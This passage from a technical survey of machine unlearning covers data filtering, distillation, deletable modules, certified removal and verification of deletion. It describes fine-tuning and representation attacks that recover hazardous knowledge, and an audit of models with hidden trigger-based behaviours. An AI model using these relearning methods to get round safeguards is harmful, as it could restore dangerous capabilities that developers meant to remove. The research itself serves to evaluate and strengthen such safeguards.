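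The researchers take this as a sign that precise targeting leads to real erasure, but their other results complicate that conclusion. For phone and licence numbers, which are much harder to guess, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. With MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. A method that changes weights everywhere also changes the ones that store the information, and this may sometimes be enough to erase it. Low precision is therefore a reason to suspect that the information is still there, but it does not prove it.

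LACUNA's answer key also has limits. It identifies the weights where training wrote the facts, but the model may need many other weights to recall them, so changing those other weights can suppress a fact without altering the ones that store it. Because the chosen weights are scattered at random and don't form whole neurons, the testbed cannot directly check a neuron-based inspection like Shone and Dunlap's. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store memories in such well-defined places.

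### Signs of unlearning

An inspection may find traces of the unlearning process itself. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) detects from a model's outputs that it has undergone unlearning, and the overactive neurons in Shone and Dunlap's models are a similar trace inside the model. Such traces are evidence that someone altered the model, but they don't show whether the information survived, because a method could remove it completely and still leave traces elsewhere.

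Such traces matter to someone who wants to hide that the model was ever trained on their data, even if the developer publishes no evidence of the deletion. An unlearned model with these traces also fails the two-sided standard, because a reference model has none.

### What a probe can show

Researchers often look for stored information with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal representations. The probe typically takes as input the representation of a question together with a proposed answer, and predicts whether the answer is correct. The simplest kind calculates w·h + b, where h is the representation and training sets the values of w and b, and classifies the answer as correct if the result is above zero.

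A successful probe may have learned the answers from its own training data. If each representation has 4,096 numbers, a simple probe can usually fit right-or-wrong labels for 1,000 examples, even if the labels are random. Its score on those examples therefore provides no evidence about the model. Researchers have to test the probe on facts that were not in its training data, because new wordings of the same facts would let it reuse what it learned. They can also train a second probe on shuffled labels. This second probe should do no better than chance on new facts.

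Even with these precautions, a probe could guess from the wording, which would work equally well on new facts. To correct for this, researchers can train a separate probe on a reference model in the same way and subtract its score.

A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use, because a representation can be correlated with the right answer without influencing the model's reply. To test for an influence, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the reply changes, as Shone and Dunlap did when they restored neurons. The blog post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a similar experiment with more controls. Removing a direction from the internal representations raised accuracy on the forgotten material for some methods. Random directions and a matched control produced no significant recovery, and general knowledge scores didn't change,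 so removing the direction had not simply repaired a damaged model.

People who have the model's weights can run the probe and read information directly, even if the model never uses it. That information therefore counts against any claim of removal that covers those people.

When an inspection finds nothing, the information may be somewhere the researchers did not look, or in a form their tools cannot read. The same blog post found no confirmed recovery for gradient difference or a variant of NPO after trying 16 configurations for each of four methods. Those configurations all looked for a direction to remove, so they may have missed knowledge suppressed in another way. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a broader doubt about an essay on neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his worry that a neuron with an apparently clear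 function could do something quite different in combination with others, which makes it hard to guarantee a complete picture.

Deeb and Roger's retraining test (RTT) is useful here because the tester does not need to know where the facts are stored. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* therefore treats removal from the weights as a stronger standard than probes failing to find the information.

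Researchers can also measure how often an inspection misses something by running it on models that they know contain something to find. Shone and Dunlap did this for hidden behaviours, though not for unlearned facts. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 models with hidden behaviours, three times each, without being told what they had learned. 凤凰网 reports that it identified the behaviour in 40 per cent of the audits when it could see only the models' outputs. This rose to 61 per cent when it could also amplify the changes made by fine-tuning, and to 75 per cent when it had neuron readings as well. One model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the test prompts mentioned that year, but the auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour all three times.

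Neuron readings can therefore reveal behaviour that the outputs never show, but a quarter of the audits that used them still failed. The same Claude model also judged whether the audits were correct, so these percentages are somewhat uncertain. An equivalent test for unlearning would include models that certainly still hold the facts in suppressed form, such as the one in which Deeb and Roger hid birthdays. If an inspection finds nothing in those models either, then finding nothing in the unlearned model is only weak evidence that the facts are gone.

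## Models that never learned the material, or were rebuilt without it

Running a test on models that are known to still hold the facts shows how often the test misses them. A tester also needs models that should pass, because a test that every model fails gives no information about unlearning. Developers can try to make such models by filtering the material out of the training data, training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one, or confining the material to deletable parts of the model. None of these methods is certain to produce a model without the information, but in at least some experiments, models made by each method have resisted recovery better than models that went through ordinary unlearning.

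### Filtering the training data

O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, which they first posted in 2025, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on web text from which they had filtered hazardous biology. The full filter has two steps:

1. A language model compiles a list of 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the hazardous subjects. Documents containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training text, go on to the second step.
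2. A small classifier estimates how likely each of these documents is to contain hazardous material, and the researchers remove those above a threshold.

The "strong" filter omits the second step and removes every document with two or more of the terms. The "weak" filter uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

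The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. Guessing can get many of these right (always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent), so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they did not show the options and compared the probability that the model gave to each answer on its own. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with the average of four general tests in the last column.

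| Training data | Options shown | Answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The models were more likely using general biology or clues in the options than knowledge from hazardous documents that may have slipped through the filter, since that knowledge should have raised the separate scores too. On these questions, 25 per cent is therefore the wrong baseline for a model that never learned the material.

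O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the research papers from which the WMDP questions came. This attack teaches the subject directly, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for all 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of a chosen subject.

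O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power.

The filter also misses some hazardous documents. Its list of terms caught about 98 per cent of those in a labelled test set. If a fact appears in 100 documents and each has a 2 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one reaches the model is 87 per cent. The model may not learn the fact from one document, but the miss rate could be higher for text unlike the scientific papers used to make the list. A list of English terms would probably miss the same facts in Hindi. Even a perfect filter would not stop the model from inferring some facts from permitted text.

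### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use hazardous information that it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on research paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool could supply the same text without the user having to find it.

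Filtering may still have removed the knowledge if the model read the answer from the abstract, since a reference model could do the same. But the product can still give a user the hazardous information. A developer who promises that it won't has to test the product with its search tool connected and count all the correct answers, without subtracting a reference score.

Adding circuit breaking to filtered models helped them resist answering even when given the abstract. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

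### Copying behaviour into a fresh model

Filtering has to happen before training. Distillation can start from a model that has already learned the material. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to each possible next token. Training minimises

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x) ÷ Q(x)],

where P(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and Q(x) the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree on every token.

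Suppose an unlearned teacher gives every token the same probability whenever it receives Korean text. A student that starts from random weights and trains only on the teacher's outputs learns to do the same, so it learns nothing about Korean, even though the teacher's weights may still contain a good deal of knowledge of the language.

The starting weights matter a great deal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained an original model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights, to match the reference model's predictions in both languages. Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as the reference model.

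The researchers next fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started from the original weights relearned Korean quickly, while the other student relearned it about as slowly as the reference model. The same thing happened when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

This is very strong evidence that a model can behave like a reference model and still retain what it was supposed to forget. TOFU's forget quality metric compares only outputs, so a student of the first type could score perfectly on it. The reference model also went through the same fine-tuning, which provides the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from most measurements of relearning speed.

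Developers usually have no reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers unlearned by ordinary methods. The fresh students relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU gave the weakest arithmetic result. Its teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3 per cent for the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt, a method that trains the model towards evenly spread probabilities.

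A student can learn information from small traces of it in the teacher's outputs. If a teacher answers "I don't know" about Al-Kuwaiti's father but still ranks "florist" above each wrong occupation, as in the earlier example, its student would learn the same ranking.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The damaged weights are

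θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). With α at 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value before the noise is added. The researchers then distil until the model regains at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on retained material, or until they have used all the training text once.

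More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, at a reported 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. However, the researchers measure compute in training steps, which leaves out the teacher predictions that each distillation step needs. By the usual estimate, these add about a third to the compute per step, so the real figure may be 80 to 107 per cent. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

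The results for hazardous knowledge are weaker. UNDO made a two-billion-parameter Gemma model relearn WMDP material more slowly, but lowered its general knowledge score by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little distillation, since they used text equivalent to only 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original training data. That is plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it by distilling this model for longer.

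### Compartments that a developer can delete

If developers know in advance which subjects they may want to remove, they can keep those subjects separate during training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The work comes from the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

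GRAM treats the usual neurons in each layer as the "core" and adds a small extra group, a module, for each sensitive subject. The combined output is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where h is the input, E₁ the core, and E₂ to E_N the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core. When the text is general, training updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so the core learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can delete the virology module.

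In the first test, the researchers treated four topics from a collection of children's stories as sensitive. They measured each model by its compute ratio, which compares it with a model trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.78 means that the model predicts as well as the full model did 78 per cent of the way through its training. In the table, LoRA refers to training a model on general stories and then adding a separate adapter for each topic.

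| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models reached 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because predicting a children's story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. GRAM was very close to filtering on every measure. The model unlearned with MaxEnt returned almost to the full model's level after brief fine-tuning.

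The second test used models with 800 million parameters and a more realistic set of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, and fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt. The fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so this test is much weaker evidence of resistance. GRAM's core had learned from about half of the batches of sensitive text, so a GRAM model without its virology module has still learned from some virology papers.

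GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which treated unlabelled text as harmless. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. But they removed labels at random, whereas a real filter may consistently miss one type of document, such as informal discussion, and the module might absorb less from those documents.

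GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind a full model of the same size on the removed subject, though Roland and colleagues note that they were still better at it than smaller ones. Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, partly because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew about a hundredfold.

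The work is preliminary. The researchers measured how well models predict text, not whether they can do harmful tasks. They also do not know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Cost and later deletion requests

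| | Cost | Deletion request after training | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The filter is cheap, but every version of the model needs its own training run | Requires retraining | Documents the filter missed |
| Distillation | Close to retraining for the strongest protection, less for weaker protection | Possible with a forget set | Traces in the teacher's outputs |
| GRAM | One training run for all versions, and a somewhat larger model | Possible only for a subject that already has a module | What the core learned |

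GRAM saves the most training when a developer wants several versions of a model. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations, so a vetted virology laboratory could have a version that other customers do not. But deleting a module removes a whole subject, so a developer could not use it to remove only Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace if he asked. The developer has to delete any unwanted module before releasing the weights, because anyone who receives a switched-off module can switch it back on.

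Distillation suits later requests best, since the developer can decide after training what to remove. Repeating it for every person would be far too expensive, so a developer would probably combine many requests, or wait until it was already distilling the model to make a smaller one. None of the three methods stops a model from using information it finds through search.

### Filtered models as controls

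O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models, which have the same architecture and number of training tokens. A researcher can therefore unlearn hazardous biology from the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the reference model. Many of the WMDP experiments in earlier sections had no such reference model.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose an unlearned version of the unfiltered model scores 35 per cent with the options shown. It has kept 10 of the original's 18 points above random guessing (25 per cent), but the filtered models also score 34 to 35 per cent, so comparing it with them gives no sign that it has kept anything.

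Testers can also use a filtered model to check whether an attack produces false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues altered their models' internal representations to draw out correct answers. This attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the answer options were shown together, but not when each answer was scored separately. They suspect that the attack taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions. A tester who had used it only on an unlearned model could have mistaken the higher score for recovered knowledge.

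Lee and colleagues' student model that started from the original weights is a useful positive control, because its outputs match a reference model's but its weights let it relearn the removed material faster. A test for hidden knowledge should flag this student and pass the reference model.

Filtered models are imperfect references. If the filter missed hazardous documents, the reference score will be too high, and the comparison may hide retained knowledge. If it also removed harmless biology, the reference model may guess worse than it should, and an unlearned model may seem to have kept more than it did. Comparing several filters gives some idea of the uncertainty. Across the four combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tried, scores with the options shown ranged from 34.0 to 36.8 per cent. With 868 questions, chance alone could produce that spread.

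### When there is no reference model

Sometimes the tester does not need a reference model. A recovery score cannot be negative, so

R(p, U) − R(p, N) ≤ R(p, U).

If the unlearned model's own score is no higher than the tolerance t, the claim holds whatever the reference model would have scored. This check works well for facts that are hard to guess, such as phone numbers, but not for four-option questions. It also cannot show that the model meets the two-sided standard.

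The tester has to estimate how often a model without the information would guess correctly. Before training, a developer can write a set of invented facts, put a random half into the training data and hold back the rest. After unlearning, the model's score on the held-back facts estimates the guessing rate, so no second model is needed. If the model already exists, the developer can fine-tune one copy on all of the invented facts and another on only those it should keep, as in TOFU. However, facts learned through fine-tuning may be easier to remove.

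An older model can serve as the reference if the material appeared after its training ended, as Book X did for Llama 3. An older model will often be less capable and so score lower when guessing, which makes the unlearned model look as if it kept more of the material than it did.

A developer could also train a small original model and a small reference model, then test the whole unlearning procedure on them. The numbers may not carry over to a larger model, since Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and full models changes with size. Failure on the small model is a good reason to doubt the method, but a pass is weaker evidence about the larger model.

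For multiple-choice tests, the easiest check is to show a model the options without the question. This catches questions whose options give away the answer, but not those that are easy to guess from general knowledge of the subject. If the unlearned model's score is above the tolerance and none of these substitutes is available, the tester can report how often the model answered correctly, but not how many of those answers came from information it had retained.

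## Mathematical certificates and proof of the deletion procedure

A test can find information that a model has kept, but it can't show that an untried attack would fail. Developers could instead offer a certificate, which is a mathematical limit on how much the deleted data can still affect the model, or prove that they carried out a particular deletion procedure. A certificate covers attacks that nobody has thought of, but so far researchers have produced them only for small models or small parts of larger ones. Proofs of procedure could in principle apply to any model, but they take a lot of computation, and a dishonest developer can get around some of them.

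### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare two ways of producing a model. One trains it on a dataset D and then removes a record x with an unlearning procedure M. The other trains it on D without x. Because training, written A, involves chance, the definition compares probabilities. M achieves ε-certified removal if

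e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ÷ P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

for every set T of possible models, every dataset D and every record x in it.

T can be any set of models, such as those that answer "Kuwait City" when asked where Al-Kuwaiti was born. Unlearning and retraining can differ by a factor of at most e^ε in how likely they are to produce a model in T. A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, also allows a small extra probability δ.

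Since T can be any set, the developer does not need a list of access paths. Hostile prompts, translations, repeated sampling, relearning and compression are all things that someone does to a finished model. None of them can push the ratio past e^ε, provided the comparison model gets the same treatment. In the notation of the first section, every path p satisfies

R(p, U) ≤ e^ε × R(p, N) + δ,

where the recovery scores are averages over the chance involved in training and unlearning. No test can establish this for every path.

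How much protection this gives depends on ε, which is easier to interpret through a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give an attacker an unlearned model or a retrained one, and the attacker has to say which it is. Guessing at random wins half the time. When δ is zero, no attacker can win more than e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) of the time. The table shows this limit. It also shows how often an unlearned model could give the removed answer if the retrained model gives it 38 per cent of the time or once in a million attempts.

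| ε | Attacker's highest win rate | Retrained model guesses 38% | Retrained model guesses 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 42% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 73.1% | 77% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.997% | 2.2% |

(The third column also uses the limit on wrong answers. At an ε of 1, a retrained model that is wrong 62 per cent of the time implies an unlearned model that is wrong at least 62 ÷ 2.72, or 23 per cent, of the time.)

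An ε of 1 therefore gives weak protection to a birthplace that people can guess from a name, but strong protection to a phone number. An ε of 10 gives the birthplace almost no protection.

The same game can score methods that have no certificate. An evaluator produces unlearned and retrained models, has several attackers guess which kind each one is, and reports the best win rate. This applies the two-sided standard, because an attacker can also recognize an unlearned model if it conspicuously avoids the removed information. But a better attacker might win more often than those tested, whereas a certificate's ε limits every attacker's win rate. The game also requires retrained models. With 100 rounds, chance alone typically moves the win rate by about 5 percentage points.

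### One corrective step, plus noise

Unlearned weights can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data even when they are close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight is zero unless a certain record was in the training data. If unlearning shrinks that weight from, say, 5 to 0.001, the model is very close to a retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero can tell the record was there.

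Their method works for linear models with a convex loss. Plotted against the weights, such a loss forms a bowl with a single lowest point, which training finds. Removing a record changes the shape of the bowl slightly and so moves the lowest point. One corrective step, known as a Newton step, estimates where it has gone:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Here w* stands for the trained weights, Δ for the slope of the removed record's part of the loss at those weights, and H for the curvature of the loss on the remaining data.

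For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and training minimises the sum of its squared distances from the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The best value is their average, 3. The step that removes the 6 uses the slope of (w − 6)² at w = 3, which is −6, and the curvature of the other two terms, which is 4. It adds the slope divided by the curvature to w, giving 3 − 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, exactly the average of 1 and 2.

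The step is exact here because a loss made of squared distances forms a parabolic bowl. Other convex losses, such as the one used in logistic regression (a common method for yes-or-no classification), curve differently, so the step leaves a small error. The direction of that error could reveal something about the removed record.

Guo and colleagues hide this leftover error with noise. During the original training, they add a term b·w to the loss, where w is the model's weights and b is a random vector that shifts the minimum of the loss. An observer who doesn't know b cannot tell how much of a small shift in the weights comes from b and how much from the leftover error. More noise gives a smaller ε but a less accurate model. The method can't certify a removal from a model already trained without this noise.

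The certificate weakens with every removal. If the developer removes m of n records in one batch, the leftover error (measured as a slope) is at most

4γm²C² ÷ (λ²(n − m)),

where γ and C depend on the loss and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The error is small for one record in a large dataset, but the limit grows with the square of m. If the developer removes the records one at a time and recalculates the curvature each time, the limit grows only in proportion to their number. With a fixed amount of noise, ε grows at the same rate as the error. A certificate with an ε of 0.01 for one record therefore becomes 1 after 100 separate removals, and about 100, which is worthless, after one batch of 100.

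These limits are worst cases. Guo and colleagues also calculate a limit from the actual data, and in their experiment on handwritten digits it was several orders of magnitude lower. They add up these limits as deletion requests arrive, and retrain the model when the total exceeds what the noise can hide. Removing oddly shaped digits shifted the weights far more than removing typical ones, so deleting a person's unusual data may add more to the total than deleting typical data would.

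On a million photographs of scenes, with an ε of 1, their model could handle over 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal took less than a 250th of the computation of retraining. Supporting these removals lowered the model's accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. However, the certificate covered only a linear classifier, whose input came from a large network trained on other images that the researchers treated as public.

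### Why large networks are out of reach

The loss of a neural network has many valleys, so retraining without a record may end in a different one, which a single small step from the old weights would not reach. Guo and colleagues say that their method does not support such models. The calculation would also be impossible at scale because H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with eight billion parameters.

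Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid any assumption about the shape of the loss. They first scale the weights down if their overall length exceeds a limit C₀. Then they fine-tune the model on the retain set for T steps, capping the size of each step's gradient at C₁ and adding random noise to every weight. Two models that started from different weights become harder to tell apart as the noise accumulates, whatever the loss looks like. In the simplest version, the noise needs a variance of

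σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁ηT)² ÷ (ε²T),

where η is the learning rate. Halving ε requires four times the variance. If the learning rate is low enough, spreading the noise over more steps reduces the amount needed in each.

Their guarantee compares the result with a model trained without the forget set and then put through the same noisy procedure. It does not ensure that the result will resemble an ordinary retrained model.

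The researchers certified networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, removing a random tenth of the training data with an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001. For a phone number that a retrained model would guess once in a million attempts, this δ matters more than ε because it allows as many as 10 extra correct guesses per million. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the noise reduced the larger network's accuracy almost to zero, but ordinary fine-tuning quickly restored it. The network reached 40 per cent accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining. It reached 50 per cent after 23 passes, compared with 30 for retraining, so the relative saving was smaller at the higher target.

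Koloskova and colleagues also put a small three-layer network on top of ResNet-18, a larger image model that they kept frozen, and unlearned only from the small network. On photographs in 100 categories, this took 32 passes to reach 60 per cent accuracy, only slightly fewer than the 34 needed for retraining.

Researchers expect very large models to be harder to certify. If every weight receives noise of the same size, the total disturbance grows with the square root of the number of weights. Under the same limits on the weights, the noise would disturb a model with eight billion weights about 630 times as much as one with 20,000. The survey *SoK* (2026) still treats certifying large models with non-convex losses as an unsolved problem.

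In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) work at a larger scale but again certify only a small part of the model. They delete records from a linear layer that uses the frozen internal representations of a model with three billion parameters. The certificate covers only the data used to train that layer. If Al-Kuwaiti's biography had been in the frozen model's training text, deleting it from the layer's data would not remove its influence on the frozen model. For a language model trained on the web, most of what people want removed is in the frozen part.

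The main concern of Zhao and colleagues is rounding. A proof uses exact arithmetic, but a deployed model is the output of software that rounds. Their service stores running totals instead of recalculating them from the data, and after many deletions these can drift away from the true totals for the remaining records. The new weights may then solve the stored equation perfectly and still be too far from the retrained ones. The researchers therefore check the actual weights before release. They calculate a correction that would bring the weights approximately to the retrained values, and use it to limit the distance still to go:

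distance ≤ ρ ÷ (1 − d),

where ρ is the size of the correction, including an allowance for rounding, and d limits how inaccurate the correction method is. If ρ is 0.0008 and d is 0.2, the weights are at most 0.001 from the retrained ones. If the limit exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, the developer has to repair the model or withhold it.

A limit on the distance between two models is a weaker guarantee than a limit on ε. Guo and colleagues' example shows that a tiny difference can still reveal a record, so the developer also needs to add noise. Compression can increase the distance, although it cannot weaken an (ε, δ) guarantee. Zhao and colleagues require a new certificate whenever the developer re-encodes the weights, so a certificate for a 16-bit model would not cover its four-bit version.

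Even with an ε of zero, the certificate would limit only the influence of the deleted records. If other documents state Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, the model could still output it without breaching the certificate. Koloskova and colleagues likewise treat removing a whole subject, such as Harry Potter, as a separate problem.

### The same weights from different data

A certificate also assumes that the developer ran the certified procedure. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that nobody can confirm this by examining the weights, because training can produce the same weights with or without a given record.

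Their argument starts from the fact that different batches of training records can change a model's weights in the same way. Each training step takes a small batch, works out how each record would change the weights, and applies the average. In an invented example with a single weight, three records would change the weight by 2, 4 and 9, an average of 5. Three other records would change it by 3, 5 and 7, also an average of 5. If someone asks the developer to delete the record behind the change of 9, the developer can leave the model alone and claim to have used the second batch, because both batches produce the same weight.

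A real model has far too many weights for a substituted batch to match the original step exactly, but large batches come close because their averages vary little. If the weight changes computed from individual records have a variance of s², the average for a batch of b records lies further than r from the overall average with a probability of at most s² ÷ (br²). When Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, substituted batches of 1,000 records reproduced the original steps to within about 0.000001.

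"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" shows that a developer can train a model on a record, then construct a training log that omits the record but produces nearly the same weights. The paper calls this forging, and concludes that neither the final weights nor a log of every training step can prove that a record went unused. A developer can only offer auditors evidence that it ran a particular algorithm.

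The forging argument convincingly shows that weights cannot prove removal, but they may still provide evidence about it. An elaborate selection of other records could perhaps produce a model that recites somebody's phone number, but ordinary retraining without that number almost never would. Certified removal is defined by comparing probabilities, so the mere possibility of forging does not undermine it. Thudi and colleagues accept that certificates give rigorous guarantees, but say that someone must also verify that the developer used the certified algorithm.

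Forged logs also turned out to be easier to detect than the small errors suggest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) models detection as a game in which a verifier picks a training step, the developer supplies a substitute batch, and the verifier recomputes the step with it. Even an honest step rarely reproduces exactly on different equipment, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. But existing forgeries produced much larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude, so a verifier who knows the normal range of error would reject them.

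Suliman and colleagues also studied perfect forgeries, in which a different batch produces exactly the same step. In theory, infinitely many such batches may exist, but a forger needs one made up of valid records, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255. The researchers conjecture that finding such a batch may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) similarly finds that a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery, unless someone has engineered the data for that purpose.

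### Providers who pass verification dishonestly

A provider may have reasons to cheat, since unlearning takes computation and can make the model worse. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied two types of verification. In the first, people plant marked examples in the data they contribute, later ask the provider to delete them, and check whether the model still responds to the marks. In the second, the provider gives a verifier a record of its retraining, and the verifier reproduces each step.

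They found that a dishonest provider can pass both by retraining without the deleted records but choosing remaining data that has a similar effect. Looking for unusually large errors would not expose this, because the provider really carries out every step in the record.

It is less clear how much personal information could survive this way. If a provider replaces a deleted photograph of a cat with similar ones, the model keeps most of what it learned about cats, which is what the provider wants. But if a deleted phone number appears in none of the remaining records, the provider would find it much harder to preserve by choosing among those records. The finding is therefore more worrying for people who want their data to stop benefiting the provider than for people who want a private detail to be unrecoverable.

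### Shards, logs and cryptographic proofs

Retraining without the deleted records achieves an ε of zero, so the simplest procedure that really removes their influence is to retrain using less computation. Xue and colleagues describe the best-known way to do this, sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training. It combines the outputs of separate sub-models, each trained on its own part of the data (a shard), so deleting a record affects only one of them. The developer can also train on each shard slice by slice, save a checkpoint after every slice, and restart from the last checkpoint saved before the deleted record was used.

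The saving depends on how the requests arrive. With K equal shards and r requests that fall at random, the share of shards that need some retraining is on average

1 − (1 − 1/K)^r.

With 20 shards, one request affects 5 per cent of them, 20 requests affect 64 per cent, and 100 requests affect over 99 per cent. A developer who handles requests in batches therefore loses most of the benefit. Each sub-model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which would probably make a language model much worse, and all 20 must run for every reply. Some later versions keep a shared model fixed and retrain only small adapters, which takes less computation but doesn't remove any records used to train the shared model.

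Sharding reduces the computation needed for deletion, but gives an outsider no evidence that the deletion took place. To provide that evidence, the developer can keep a log of the checkpoint, batch and settings for each training step. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in that entry changes. Altering an old entry would then change every later fingerprint. If the developer published the final fingerprint before any deletion request arrived, it could not rewrite the original log afterwards without detection.

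Thudi and colleagues point out that protecting a log from changes is not enough, because the developer can always create a new one. Logs also need a lot of storage. For a model with eight billion parameters, 1,000 checkpoints take about 16 terabytes. Reproducing every step takes as much computation as the retraining itself, and checking a random sample may miss the forged steps. Suppose a person's record was used in 3 of 100,000 steps and the developer forged only those. A verifier who reproduces 1,000 random steps has about a 3 per cent chance of checking any of them. The verifier would do far better to look up in the original log which steps used the record, which is another reason for the developer to commit to that log early.

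A verifier who reproduces the steps also has to see the data. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, avoid this by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, apply them to retraining:

1. The provider publishes commitments to the dataset and the model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it fixes the contents without showing them.
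2. When a request arrives, the provider retrains without the specified data and publishes a commitment to the new model.
3. The provider produces a proof that the stated training procedure, run on the updated dataset, gives the new model.

*zkUnlearner* adds a hidden table of ones and zeros that switches individual records, features or class labels on or off in the calculation. The provider can then leave the committed dataset unchanged, and outsiders do not learn which records it deleted or how many.

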